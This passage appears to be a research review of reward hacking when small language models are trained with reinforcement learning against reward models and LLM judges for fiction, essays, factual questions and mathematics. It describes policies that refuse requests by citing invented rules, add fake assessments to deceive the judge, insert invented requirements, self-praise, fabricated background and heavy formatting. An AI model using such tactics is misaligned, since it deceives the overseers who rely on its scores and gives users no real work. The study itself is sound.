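A penalty also has to be added before a fault has spread to every story. If 8 of 16 stories trigger it, their scores fall by a quarter of a point relative to the group's mean, and the other 8 rise by the same amount. If 15 trigger it, the one story without the fault gains 0.47 points and the others lose only 0.03 each. If all 16 trigger it, the penalty has no effect on their advantages, as happened with "galactic". Rounds five steps apart are frequent enough to catch many habits while some stories are still free of them.

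### Retraining the reward model

Another way to deal with these faults would be to correct the reward model and retrain the policy. Baldo and colleagues tried this in a separate experiment, in which the policy wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient. That reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgements, and the policy had exploited it too.

The researchers built about 15,000 corrective pairs from replies written during training. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model. The rejected reply was for the same conversation and triggered at least one penalty. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the roughly 30,000 original examples.

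The new reward model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.61 per cent, compared with 78.48 per cent for the old one. When a policy was trained on the new model, its score on the outside benchmark rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with the old model.

The reward model's test accuracy did not predict this. Ordinary test pairs measure how well a reward model ranks the replies people usually write, and these may contain few of the tricks a policy learns after 100 steps of training. A reward model could get much better or much worse at scoring those tricks correctly with hardly any change in its test accuracy.

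The way the pairs were built may also have preserved some of the old biases. Every preferred reply had to score well with the original reward model, so the new pairs could correct only the biases that the penalties described and would tend to reinforce any others it had.

When the researchers added penalties to training with the new reward model, GLM wrote 15 of them. These overlap considerably with the earlier penalties, although Baldo and colleagues describe them as mostly different. Both lists include a penalty titled "Stacked multi-part questions", and both include penalties for restating the patient's words before asking a question. So the retraining failed to remove some old tricks and also allowed new ones.

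One new fault was replying with almost nothing, such as the single word "Night." Many of the original penalties had been for padding, so the corrective pairs may have trained the new reward model to score shorter replies higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues saw a similar overcorrection when they retrained reward models on lists and flattery.

This was one round of retraining on one task. Several rounds, or pairs labelled by psychologists instead of by a model's penalties, might have worked better. Nobody has reported the same test for stories, but the LitBench reward model would have a similar problem, since correcting its tendency to reward epilogues would not address the next feature the policy learns to exploit.

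### How far to trust the benchmark

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also marked the EQ-Bench stories. If GLM gives unusually low marks to stories with epilogues, the model in the second run learned to avoid them and then got higher marks from GLM for doing so. Some of the improvement could therefore come from matching GLM's preferences. Baldo and colleagues had two other models mark the same conversations in their counselling experiment and got similar results, but they didn't repeat this check for stories.

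The decline in the first run doesn't have this problem, because GLM wasn't used in that training. But the decline was measured by an LLM judge, and there is good reason to doubt the scores such judges give fiction. Sui and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 score published fiction using EQ-Bench's rubric. Stories from *The New Yorker* scored 78.6, while stories by three leading language models scored between 82 and 84. If these scores were accurate, models would already write better stories than the professionals the magazine publishes. Tutone and colleagues found that a different judge also favored machine-written stories.

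The judge did rank human writing sensibly. It gave a curated set of amateur stories 60.9 and an unselected set 45.8, both well below *The New Yorker*. A general preference for machine prose would also matter less in Baldo and colleagues' experiment, because every story came from a version of the same model, so the preference would raise all the scores without necessarily changing their order.

Length is unlikely to explain the decline either. Sui and colleagues report that LLM judges tend to give longer stories higher scores. If GLM does the same, the longer stories should have benefited, but their scores fell. EQ-Bench also cuts stories off at 4,000 characters to limit this bias. If the cut applies to the rubric scores, the judge received only about the first 700 words of each story and none of the repeated epilogues, so the lower scores would have to come from the openings.

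A larger gap in the benchmark is that none of its 22 criteria directly measures tension. Sui and colleagues measured it by having a model predict a story's ending 100 times after each sentence, then counting the wrong predictions. With at least 80 per cent of the story revealed, 61 per cent of predictions were still wrong for *New Yorker* stories, compared with 22 per cent for stories by the top ten models on EQ-Bench.

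They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 plan its stories scene by scene, deciding in advance what to withhold from the reader. The share of wrong predictions late in the story rose from 14 to 34 per cent, while the EQ-Bench score rose only from 82 to 85, which was not statistically significant. Unpredictable endings aren't always good, since nonsense is also hard to predict, but the result shows that a large change in plot can leave the benchmark score almost unchanged. Several faults in the Dynalize list, such as villains who convert at once and guilt that a surprise revelation wipes away, are failures of tension, so the benchmark could easily have missed much of the damage they did.

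The experiment had no human readers, but adding some would be fairly cheap. They could compare pairs of stories, one from the first run's peak and one from step 200, and choose the better one without knowing which was which. Each reader should also see at least ten stories from the same version of the model, so that repetition across stories can affect their judgment.

### Faults that penalties miss

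Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only respond to a fault after it has appeared in the policy's writing. By the time a penalty takes effect, training has been rewarding the fault for several steps. The method also depends on GLM detecting the fault. If GLM shares a bias with the reward model, such as a tolerance for ornate nonsense, it won't propose a penalty, and the bias will continue to shape the writing.

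Collapse onto one theme is especially hard to penalise. GLM reads stories for 16 prompts at once and could detect that most of them mention a galaxy, but the judge that applies the penalties reads one story at a time, and the word "galactic" is fine in a single story about space. None of the 15 penalties mentions the word. The closest is a general penalty for inflating a story's stakes to cosmic scale.

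Penalties can also discourage good writing. One applies to stories that insert system logs, ledger pages or classified documents, and another to stories that repeat a line from the prompt as a refrain. Novelists have used documents and refrains well for centuries, and *Dracula* consists almost entirely of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. GLM was instructed to write penalties narrow enough to spare good stories, but the paper doesn't test whether it succeeded. Running the 15 penalties on LitBench's winning stories would show how often they apply to fiction that readers liked.

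The results for stories come from one run with penalties and one without, both done by the team that designed the method. Repeating each run several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance, and whether training on this reward model always leads to stories set in space.

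## Training against judges that reason before they score

The reward model behind the "galactic" stories scored each story without written reasoning. A judge that worked through a story before scoring it might detect that a third epilogue adds nothing. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether these reasoning judges are safer to train against. At least one policy trained on them stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote refusals that led the judge to rate refusing as correct. The reasoning judges had looked safer at first because the policies trained on them also scored highly with a stronger judge.

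### Small judges that copy a large one

Researchers from Meta and Yale repeated the 2022 gold-judge experiment with a much more capable gold judge, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. It gave scores from 0 to 9 to answers to a wide range of user requests, not only requests for fiction. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges, all versions of the open model Qwen3 with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

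The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, which is known as distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning, in which each valid score earned a reward of

1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81.

An error of three points lowers the reward by 0.11, and an error of nine points, the largest possible, lowers it to zero. In practice, this stage mainly stopped the judges from producing malformed output.

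Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, a judge that put 60 per cent on a 7 and 40 per cent on an 8 would give a reward of 7.4. Fractional rewards separate drafts that would tie on a whole-number scale. The gold judge gave no rewards to the models, but it scored saved copies of them on 1,000 new requests.

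### Two different curves

Most policies trained on non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from those judges. The gold judge's scores for the same policies rose and then fell, as in 2022. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

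With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores also kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, the scores still fell, but less severely.

### Refusals with invented reasons

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found the same strategy throughout. In one case, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused, citing an invented rule that forbade exactly this request. It then added an assessment that the refusal was correct, formatted so that the assessment could pass for someone else's.

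In its reasoning, the gold judge treated the invented rule as real, concluded that refusing was right, found no sign of manipulation and decided on a score of 9. Liu and colleagues had already instructed it to treat any text crafted to win a high score as very poor, because policies in their early runs had produced such text. They later rewrote the instructions to target these refusals specifically, but the gold judge still failed to detect them.

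The experiment had no human ratings, but this was clearly reward hacking, since the user asked for an essay and didn't get one. It is less clear whether the slow gains earlier in training came from better answers, because the published example comes from step 1,100.

### A high rank in creative writing

The same policy did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with 250 creative writing requests. GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a model's score is roughly the percentage of comparisons it wins. The benchmark also includes scores with "style control", a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting.

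| Model | Score with style control | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the reasoning judge | 89.6 | 85.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.2 | 85.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 88.8 |

The lead over R1 is much smaller than the margin of error of about two points, and without style control the policy falls slightly behind R1 and clearly behind Gemini 2.5, so its exact rank means little. But a small model that had learned to refuse ordinary requests should have scored far below these models with or without style control. Style control raised its score by four points, so correcting for surface features did not protect against this strategy.

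The strategy worked less well on the benchmark's harder requests, mostly about programming and mathematics, where the policy scored 39.1. Policies that started from the two Qwen models also scored lower on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b may share weaknesses because both come from OpenAI. Having another developer's judge score the same answers would help show whether the deception also works on models from outside OpenAI.

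### Rubrics, longer reasoning and pairwise judging

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find what caused the gold scores to rise. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers (100 is perfect, 0 is chance) and the result of training policies on it.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's view of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
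| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but uneven |
| 8B, about 980 tokens of reasoning | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |
| 4B, full reasoning with distillation | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |

For the rubric test, the gold judge wrote a list of criteria for each request. The lists raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but they didn't stop reward hacking when policies trained on the fine-tuned version of that judge.

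A judge's agreement with the gold judge poorly predicted what happened in training. The judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge more often than any other in the table, yet the policies exploited it. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite results. The one that led to rising gold scores had been trained on the gold judge's reasoning.

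Distillation may have made the gold judge less useful as a check. A judge trained only on scores probably has weaknesses of its own, and the gold judge gives a policy lower scores for exploiting them. A judge that has also learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning may have copied its weaknesses, so the two are more likely to overrate the same text. Liu and colleagues conclude instead that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning can be critical to its effectiveness. Both could be true, because if the distilled judge has fewer weaknesses of its own, those left for the policy to exploit would mostly be the ones copied from the gold judge.

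In a pairwise version, the judge compared each of a request's eight drafts with the others, and a draft's reward was the share of those comparisons it won. Eight drafts make 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long as with single scores. With a non-reasoning judge, the policy again scored well in training and badly with the gold judge.

Trained with a reasoning judge, the Llama policy scored 90.8 on Arena-Hard's creative writing requests and 86.2 on its hard requests, close to o3 on both. Its answers added invented requirements to the user's request and then met them. They also contained repeated self-praise. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's own, which put the competing answer at a disadvantage.

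### Stronger judges in mathematics and medicine

A stronger judge still helps, and the benefit is easier to measure where answers can be right or wrong. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics with judges that marked answers right or wrong without seeing the solution or writing any reasoning. Late in training, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 99 per cent of the smallest policy's wrong answers. A judge from the same family with 3 billion parameters accepted 86 per cent, and one with 7 billion accepted 47 per cent.

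The policy initially solved 33 per cent of new problems. Training against the two smaller judges reduced this to 9 and 25 per cent. With the largest judge it stayed at 33 per cent, so even training against the strongest judge didn't improve the policy's mathematics. One wrong answer that this judge accepted, from a larger policy, was correct until the final step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

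In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, on medical and scientific questions that each had a rubric. At each check, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that three leading models all rejected. For medical questions, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak judge and stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one.

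The strong judge here is the same model that Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge, which the refusals deceived. The rubrics may explain the difference, because the ones in this study listed specific content that an answer should contain, and a refusal contains almost none of it. A rubric for fiction can't easily do the same, because a good story may contain almost anything.

Even with the strong judge, training didn't clearly improve the answers as a whole. When judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

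### Exploiting reasoning and exploiting taste

Ornament raises a score by matching a judge's preferences, and training can add it a few metaphors at a time. The refusals raised scores by giving the judge a false premise, that a rule forbade the essay. The judge could then reason sensibly from that premise to a high score. Longer reasoning doesn't correct this unless it includes checking the premise, which came from the text the judge was supposed to evaluate.

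A refusal alone would probably score badly, as would an invented rule attached to half an essay. The strategy may therefore raise the score only when several parts appear in the same draft. That would help explain why the gold scores rose slowly for hundreds of steps and then rose sharply, although Liu and colleagues didn't test the parts separately. The story model trained on Reddit votes ran for only 200 steps, so it had much less time to develop such a strategy.

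The refusals are also much easier for people to catch. Anyone who reads one can see that the essay is missing, and a developer could count refusals automatically during training. Badly used metaphors are harder to count, so ornament could be the more lasting problem for a developer training a fiction model, even though the refusals are the worse failure.

When a judge mistakenly rewards a false claim about the rules or a simile, GRPO reinforces either one in the same way, and the policy gets no signal that the judge was wrong. Judges that reason can still favor ornate writing, since GPT models rated literary nonsense highly even with reasoning turned on.

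### Formatting that won over GPT-4o

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, April 2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to answer factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset. GPT-4o graded each answer by comparing it with the correct one, without writing out any reasoning. After about 400 steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct suddenly rose, both on HotpotQA and on SimpleQA, a set of questions the model had never trained on.

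The post gives several figures for SimpleQA, and they measure different things:

- About 95 per cent is the share marked correct on the training curves after the jump.
- 31.3 per cent is the share marked correct at the end of training on a fixed sample of 150 questions, or 47 answers. Su considers this the cleaner measurement, but doesn't explain why it is so much lower.
- 6.7 per cent is the share of all 150 answers that contained the correct answer or its main words, or 10 answers. The post's summary calls it a share of the answers marked correct, which its own table contradicts.
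- 85 per cent is the share of the 47 answers marked correct that did not contain the correct answer, or 40 answers.

Before training, 8 of the model's answers were marked correct and 12 contained the correct answer. After training, its grade on the fixed sample was almost six times as high, while its knowledge had, if anything, declined slightly.

The answers had become longer and had more headings, bold text and bullet points. More than half of the HotpotQA answers also included a section of made-up background, which gave the judge false information much as the invented rules did.

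To test the effect of formatting alone, Su asked GPT-4o to restructure the untrained model's answers without changing their content. The share marked correct on SimpleQA rose from 5.3 to 17.3 per cent. This is good evidence of a bias towards formatting, but GPT-4o may have added correct facts, and Su doesn't report how many of the rewritten answers contained the correct answer. When a newer OpenAI model did the rewriting, the share rose to 20 per cent, which could reflect better formatting or more knowledge.

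GPT-4o was also consistent. It graded the trained model's answers five times, and at least 95 per cent of them got the same grade every time. Su later replaced the long grading prompt with one of a few lines and hasn't seen the problem since. But the problem had appeared in only one of the original 16 runs, so its absence doesn't prove that the new prompt fixed it.

### When several judges agree

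Developers who distrust a single judge can use several, and many pipelines treat agreement among judges as a sign of quality. This is risky because judges can agree on a bad response. The invented refusals, for example, scored well with the judge used in training, the gold judge and GPT-4.1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a 2026 paper from Apple, measures how little a panel can add. Its nine judges made so many of the same mistakes that together they were worth about two independent ones, and the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. A standard formula shows why adding judges doesn't help much. If the errors of every two judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth

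n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.4, nine judges are worth 2.1 and ninety are worth just under 2.5, which is also the limit for any number of judges.

Training can make the problem worse by teaching a policy to produce wrong answers that different judges accept. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained policies on their own verdicts about school mathematics. The share of answers they approved rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that was correct stayed at 20 per cent. A strict panel of judges from three model families accepted 55 per cent of the resulting wrong answers, and using the panel's verdicts as the reward didn't solve the problem.

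Unlike the tasks in those studies, fiction has no correct answers to check against, so an error shared by its judges can easily look like a consensus about quality. In February 2026, the maker of six AI-written short stories presented them as close to the best then possible. A panel of leading language models had refined each story through hundreds of edits, ratings, comparisons and debates, and models outside the panel also rated the stories highly. A human reader found them full of machine mannerisms and asked whether "best" meant only that language models liked them. The maker replied that they were meant to be the kind of story that language models rate most highly.

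Each story also had to include ten specified elements, and the maker says this rarely produces fiction that people enjoy. That could explain part of the reader's reaction. But the maker also found that language models didn't rate a story written without such constraints any higher, so their ratings seem not to have reflected the harm the constraints do. Both the reader's opinion and the outside models' approval are weak evidence. The reader was one person who knew that machines had written the stories, and the models may share the tastes of the panel that did the editing.

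## Reward designs meant to stop surface gaming in writing

Judges with the same preferences can't correct one another, so some developers have instead changed how a verdict becomes a training signal, what a reward model learns from, or which texts the policy learns from. Four teams tested such designs on creative writing in 2025 and 2026, and all reported better writing. Every evaluation included human readers, who checked only some of the reported gains.

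### Comparing drafts with one another

Models trained on reward-model scores sometimes end a piece of writing by praising it. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes models that add long explanations of how well a response meets the user's requirements, even when it doesn't. The Alibaba team tried to prevent both this and excessive length by replacing the single score with a comparison.

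The judge is a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. It reads two responses to the same request, writes criteria suited to that pair, criticises both responses and gives each a score from 0 to 10. During policy training, the judge compares every response in a group with a reference response picked at random from the same group. A response that scores higher than the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other response gets −1.

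Suppose the four lighthouse drafts always score 6, 5, 9 and 6. If draft A is the reference, C gets +1 and the others get −1, including A, which can't beat itself. C would also get +1 for a score of 6.1, so a draft gains nothing extra by being far more ornate than its rivals. If C is the reference, every draft gets −1. The system discards lopsided groups like this because they give little information about which drafts are better and could teach the policy the reference's quirks. With 16 drafts, it discards a group if 13 or more get the same verdict.

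This limits how much reward a surface feature can add in one step, but it doesn't stop the judge from favouring the feature. If the judge always prefers drafts with more similes, those drafts still get +1 more often and the policy still learns to add similes.

For the main test, Jia and colleagues started from a base model that had only been pretrained. They trained one copy with an ordinary reward model and GRPO, and another, called Writing-Zero, with comparisons. The table gives average lengths for both and for a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, but the paper doesn't state the unit.

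| Training | Whole response | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 1,872 | 417 |
| Comparisons (Writing-Zero) | 1,292 | 58 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1,251 | 125 |

If the first column includes the explanations, they made up 22 per cent of a response after ordinary training and 4.5 per cent after training with comparisons. The change in their length would account for 359 of the 580 units between the two totals.

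This is a large difference, but the runs differed in both the judge and the training algorithm, so it isn't clear which change produced it. The ordinary run is also a weak comparison because some of its responses turned into gibberish early in training.

The breakdown did not show in the scores from WritingBench, a public benchmark with automatic scoring. The broken model scored 8.87 out of 10, the highest of the nine results in the paper, while Writing-Zero scored 8.29. Jia and colleagues attribute the high score to reward hacking. On their own set of 211 requests, Writing-Zero scored higher, with 3.84 against 2.83 for the broken model. Those scores came from another reward model, trained on human preferences between responses to the same requests. It probably reflects readers' opinions better than WritingBench does, but it is still an automated judge.

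The comparison judge was also less accurate than the ordinary reward model, which had far more training data. It picked the preferred text in 57.5 per cent of 1,036 pairs from creative and cultural writing, compared with 64.7 per cent for the reward model. As Liu and colleagues found with reasoning judges, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs did not predict how well a policy would learn from it.

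The two judges may also share some biases. The team trained the comparison judge on writing pairs in which an ordinary reward model gave the preferred response a high score and a clear lead. This filter would tend to remove pairs in which readers had rejected a long or ornate response that the reward model liked.

The human readers compared a different model, Writing-R1, which Jia and colleagues trained with comparisons after supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the readers' verdicts on 166 requests.

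| Writing-R1 compared with | Better | About the same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before this training | 47 | 106 | 13 |
| The same model trained with an ordinary reward model | 28 | 120 | 18 |

The first row shows a clear improvement. The difference in the second could easily be chance, because a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur nearly one time in five if readers had no preference. Readers confirmed that reinforcement learning had improved the writing, but not that comparisons worked better than ordinary scores. The large differences in length and self-praise come from the other pair of runs, for which the paper reports no human judgments.

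### Learning from professional edits

A preference label doesn't show why one text won, but the reason is easier to find when the two texts are nearly the same. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) paired paragraphs by language models with versions edited by professional writers. If an editor cuts "trembling amber heart" from the lighthouse story and leaves the rest alone, a reward model trained on that pair can't learn to link the preference to a better plot.

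The collection contains 1,282 such pairs, covering fiction and non-fiction. The paragraphs are 150 to 400 words long, and the writers made about eight edits to each, removing faults such as clichés, redundancy and needless explanation. Each paragraph has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,000 pairs to train a small reward model both to predict the score of one paragraph and to choose the better of two. Training on both tasks worked slightly better than training on scores alone and clearly better than training on choices alone.

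They tested it on 4,729 judgements from five existing collections, four of which had expert labels. One collection pairs human writing with machine writing, and a commercial detector of machine-written text agreed with the experts on every pair. A judge can therefore do well on that collection without assessing quality, so the table also gives the average over the other four.

| Judge | Agreement, all five (%) | Agreement, other four (%) |
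|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on edits | 74.3 | 67.9 |
| Pangram, a detector of machine-written text | 65.0 | 56.2 |
| o3, prompted | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 60.5 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 40.9 | 49.3 |

The edit-trained model still leads, but its advantage over o3 shrinks from 10 points to about 4. Some of the remaining pairs also compare human writing with machine writing.

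Prompted judges did especially badly on held-out pairs from the editing collection. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 38 per cent of them and o3 on 41 per cent, so both usually chose the version the experts liked less. The edit-trained model agreed on 73 per cent. This is good evidence that editors and prompted judges rate paragraphs by different criteria, and that a reward model can learn the editors' preferences from fairly few examples.

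### Picking the best of twenty edits

A reward model can't improve a paragraph by itself, so Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to imitate the editing. The editing model lists faulty phrases in a draft, proposes a replacement for each, and inserts them. It produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts. The reward model scored these versions, and the system removed any that scored below the original.

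Nine writers, recruited through leading creative writing programmes in the United States, then ranked three versions of each text: the original draft, a randomly chosen edit and the edit with the highest score. Three writers ranked each set. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 2.26 for the original, 2.09 for the random edit and 1.58 for the highest-scoring edit. Editing alone therefore improved the average rank by 0.17, and choosing the highest-scoring edit improved it by another 0.51. The highest-scoring edit came first on average in fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy alike.

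Across all pairs of versions, the writers preferred the higher-scoring one 66 per cent of the time, and 72.2 per cent when the scores differed by more than a point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed with the reward model only 55 per cent of the time. This could be a problem in GRPO, which can turn such small differences into large advantages.

In this experiment, professional writers judged the texts that the reward model had selected, which makes it the most direct human evidence for any of these designs. However, the selection pressure was weak, since choosing one of 20 versions produces a KL divergence of only about 2 nats by the best-of-n formula. The team didn't use the reward model for reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what a policy would learn to exploit over hundreds of steps.

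The training data also limits what the reward model can learn. A 400-word paragraph is too short to show faults in a story's overall structure, such as an unnecessary third epilogue, and an editor who works on one paragraph at a time has no reason to object to an image that appears in many other stories.

A later version of the reward model has another weakness. To teach it to recognise excellent human prose, the researchers added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative writing students, all scored 7.5. With short prompts, the new version gave writing by language models median scores between 4.8 and 6.6, and writing by award-winning authors a median of 8.9. However, the researchers based the added scores on who wrote each paragraph rather than on a reader's opinion of it. The reward model may partly have learned to recognise human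 writing, so a policy trained on it could raise its score by seeming human without writing better.

### Human stories in the training group

Rajendhran and colleagues had an LLM judge apply a detailed rubric to whole stories. Models trained towards the rubric's positive criteria, such as distinctive voice and vivid scenes, began to write purple prose throughout, so the team added a penalty for overwrought language.

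Very short stories also scored too well, because they gave the judge fewer sentences to find faults in. If a story is shorter than requested, its reward is now multiplied by the square root of the ratio of its length to the requested length, so a story a quarter of the requested length gets half the reward. Other automatic checks penalise repetition and blank output.

The design's other main feature is a published human story in each GRPO group. Rajendhran and colleagues took 1,388 stories from 100 anthologies and had a model infer a prompt that might have produced each one. The policy writes five stories for the prompt, and the published story is the sixth in the group. The judge scores the published story on the same rubric as the policy's stories but never compares them directly.

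The five policy stories get their usual advantages, with a mean μ and standard deviation σ that leave the human story out. The human story gets

advantage = α × (its score − μ) / σ,

where α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. If the policy's stories average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the human story scores 65, its advantage is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Training then makes the words of the human story more probable, which amounts to imitation with a strength that depends on the judge.

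Ordinary GRPO can't correct a habit that all the policy's stories share, such as using the word "galactic", but the human story is an example of something the policy would not have written.

However, this helps only while the judge scores the human story above the policy's average. If the story scored below that average, its advantage would be negative and training would make its prose less probable. That was unlikely on average in this experiment, because in testing GPT-5.4 gave human stories 68.7 and the finished model, POLARIS-9B, 52.1. But GPT-5.4 gave its own stories 72.4, and a policy whose stories scored that well could learn to avoid the human ones.

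The measured benefit of the human stories is small at ordinary lengths. A matching run without them scored 49.7 overall, 2.4 points lower. The gap was 6.4 points when the requested length was 8,000 to 12,000 words, much longer than any story in training. There was only one run of each kind, so chance may explain part of the difference. All these scores came from GPT-5.4.

The penalty for overwrought language had surprisingly little effect on how ornate the stories were. The next table gives GPT-5.4's marks, from 0 to 20, for five faults on a related rubric, where lower is better.

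| Fault | Before training | POLARIS-9B | GPT-5.4's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak dialogue | 11.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Amateurish writing | 11.6 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Telling instead of showing | 13.9 | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| Purple prose | 15.5 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
| Forced poetry or metaphor | 17.4 | 16.3 | 8.4 |

The penalty may have stopped the prose from becoming more ornate, but it barely reduced the existing ornament. Rajendhran and colleagues suggest that overwrought prose may be tied more closely to the original model's style than the other faults are.

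A much heavier penalty for forced metaphor would inflate the scores of some bad writing. The team also trained a model by supervised fine-tuning on the same human stories, and its output was barely coherent. It scored only 1.4 for forced metaphor because it attempted so little. Under the benchmark's standard formula, which gives that fault five times the weight of the others, the failed model scored 41.9, well above the original model's 32.2 and close to POLARIS-9B's 45.7. With equal weights, which the team chose, the failed model fell to 26.0 and POLARIS-9B rose to 59.8.

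### A high rank and an even contest

In pairwise comparisons on the creative writing prompts of EQ-Bench, POLARIS-9B ranked third of 14 models, behind only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On prompts made from the anthologies, it ranked fourth of 15, behind the same two models and the human stories. These are high ranks for a model with 9 billion parameters, but the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had also provided the reward in training.

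The ranks come from Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. A gap of g points between two ratings implies that the higher-rated side should win a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)).

Rajendhran and colleagues also ran the comparison on five models with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. The expected shares calculated from both sets of ratings can be compared with the results of their blinded study with human readers.

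| POLARIS-9B against | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, the model it started from | 86% | 80% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size | 70% | 61% | 51.2% |

The human figures count a tie as half a win. Their 95 per cent intervals are 55 to 80 per cent in the first row and 41 to 61 per cent in the second. Gemini's figures are above both intervals, and Claude's are almost exactly at their upper ends. Gemini, the judge used in training, therefore favoured POLARIS-9B the most, and people favoured it the least.

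Some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks. The automated judges compared responses to 32 EQ-Bench prompts, one quality at a time. The readers gave overall ratings to 60 texts, 36 of which came from a benchmark of long-form writing that isn't limited to fiction. One prompt asked for the background to a study of an online supermarket system. There were also only two readers, and their ratings agreed only moderately.

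Even so, people clearly preferred POLARIS-9B to the model it started from. They saw no difference between it and Qwen3.5-27B, which Gemini ranked four places lower on the EQ-Bench prompts. They did not read stories from the run without human references, so the evidence that those references help comes entirely from automated scores.

The readers' comments match the marks for purple prose. They liked the stories' ambition and atmosphere but found the language heavy and full of jargon, and they noticed contradictory details. One ghost story begins with the explanation that people used to measure rooms in square footage but must now measure them "in latency". An automated judge gave it 83 out of 100. One reader gave it 4 out of 5 and called it creative but muddled. The other gave it 1 and called it "just bizarre".

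Training on published stories also led the model to memorise some of them. The model produced no long copied passages in 500 tests when given only prompts. When the researchers also supplied the reasoning used in training and the first 50 to 200 tokens of a story, the model reproduced the next 2,048 tokens exactly in 6 to 7 per cent of cases.

### Making a broken instruction decisive

A text can also score highly for its prose without meeting every requirement in the request. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who wants help answering a patient's thank-you letter and specifies the exact opening sentence. A model trained only on a writing reward wrote a warm letter but left out that sentence.

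The researchers, most of them at Tencent, combined a reward model trained on 200,000 comparisons by people with a language model that lists the constraints in a request, such as word limits and formats, and checks whether the response meets each one. A response that fails any constraint counts as failing the whole request.

Liao and colleagues then set the penalty separately for each group, so that every draft that breaks a rule ends up below the group's mean. With n drafts, of which k break a rule, the penalty is at least

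(n × m + n × γ − T) / (n − k),

where m is the highest score among the rule-breakers, T is the total of all the scores and γ is the required distance below the mean, usually 0.5.

Suppose the lighthouse prompt had set a word limit and only draft C exceeded it. The scores 6, 5, 9 and 6 add up to 26, so the penalty is (36 + 2 − 26) / 3 = 4. Draft C falls from 9 to 5, which is below the new mean of 5.5, so training makes C less probable even though it had the highest writing score. A fixed half-point penalty, like those Baldo and colleagues added during training, would leave C ahead at 8.5. If every draft breaks a rule, the system discards the group.

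The team tested several rewards on Qwen2.5-32B. A Claude model scored the writing for WritingBench, and IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions.

| Reward in training | WritingBench (out of 10) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.14 | 83.4 |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 80.4 |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 82.8 |
| Equal average of the two | 7.13 | 84.0 |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 86.7 |

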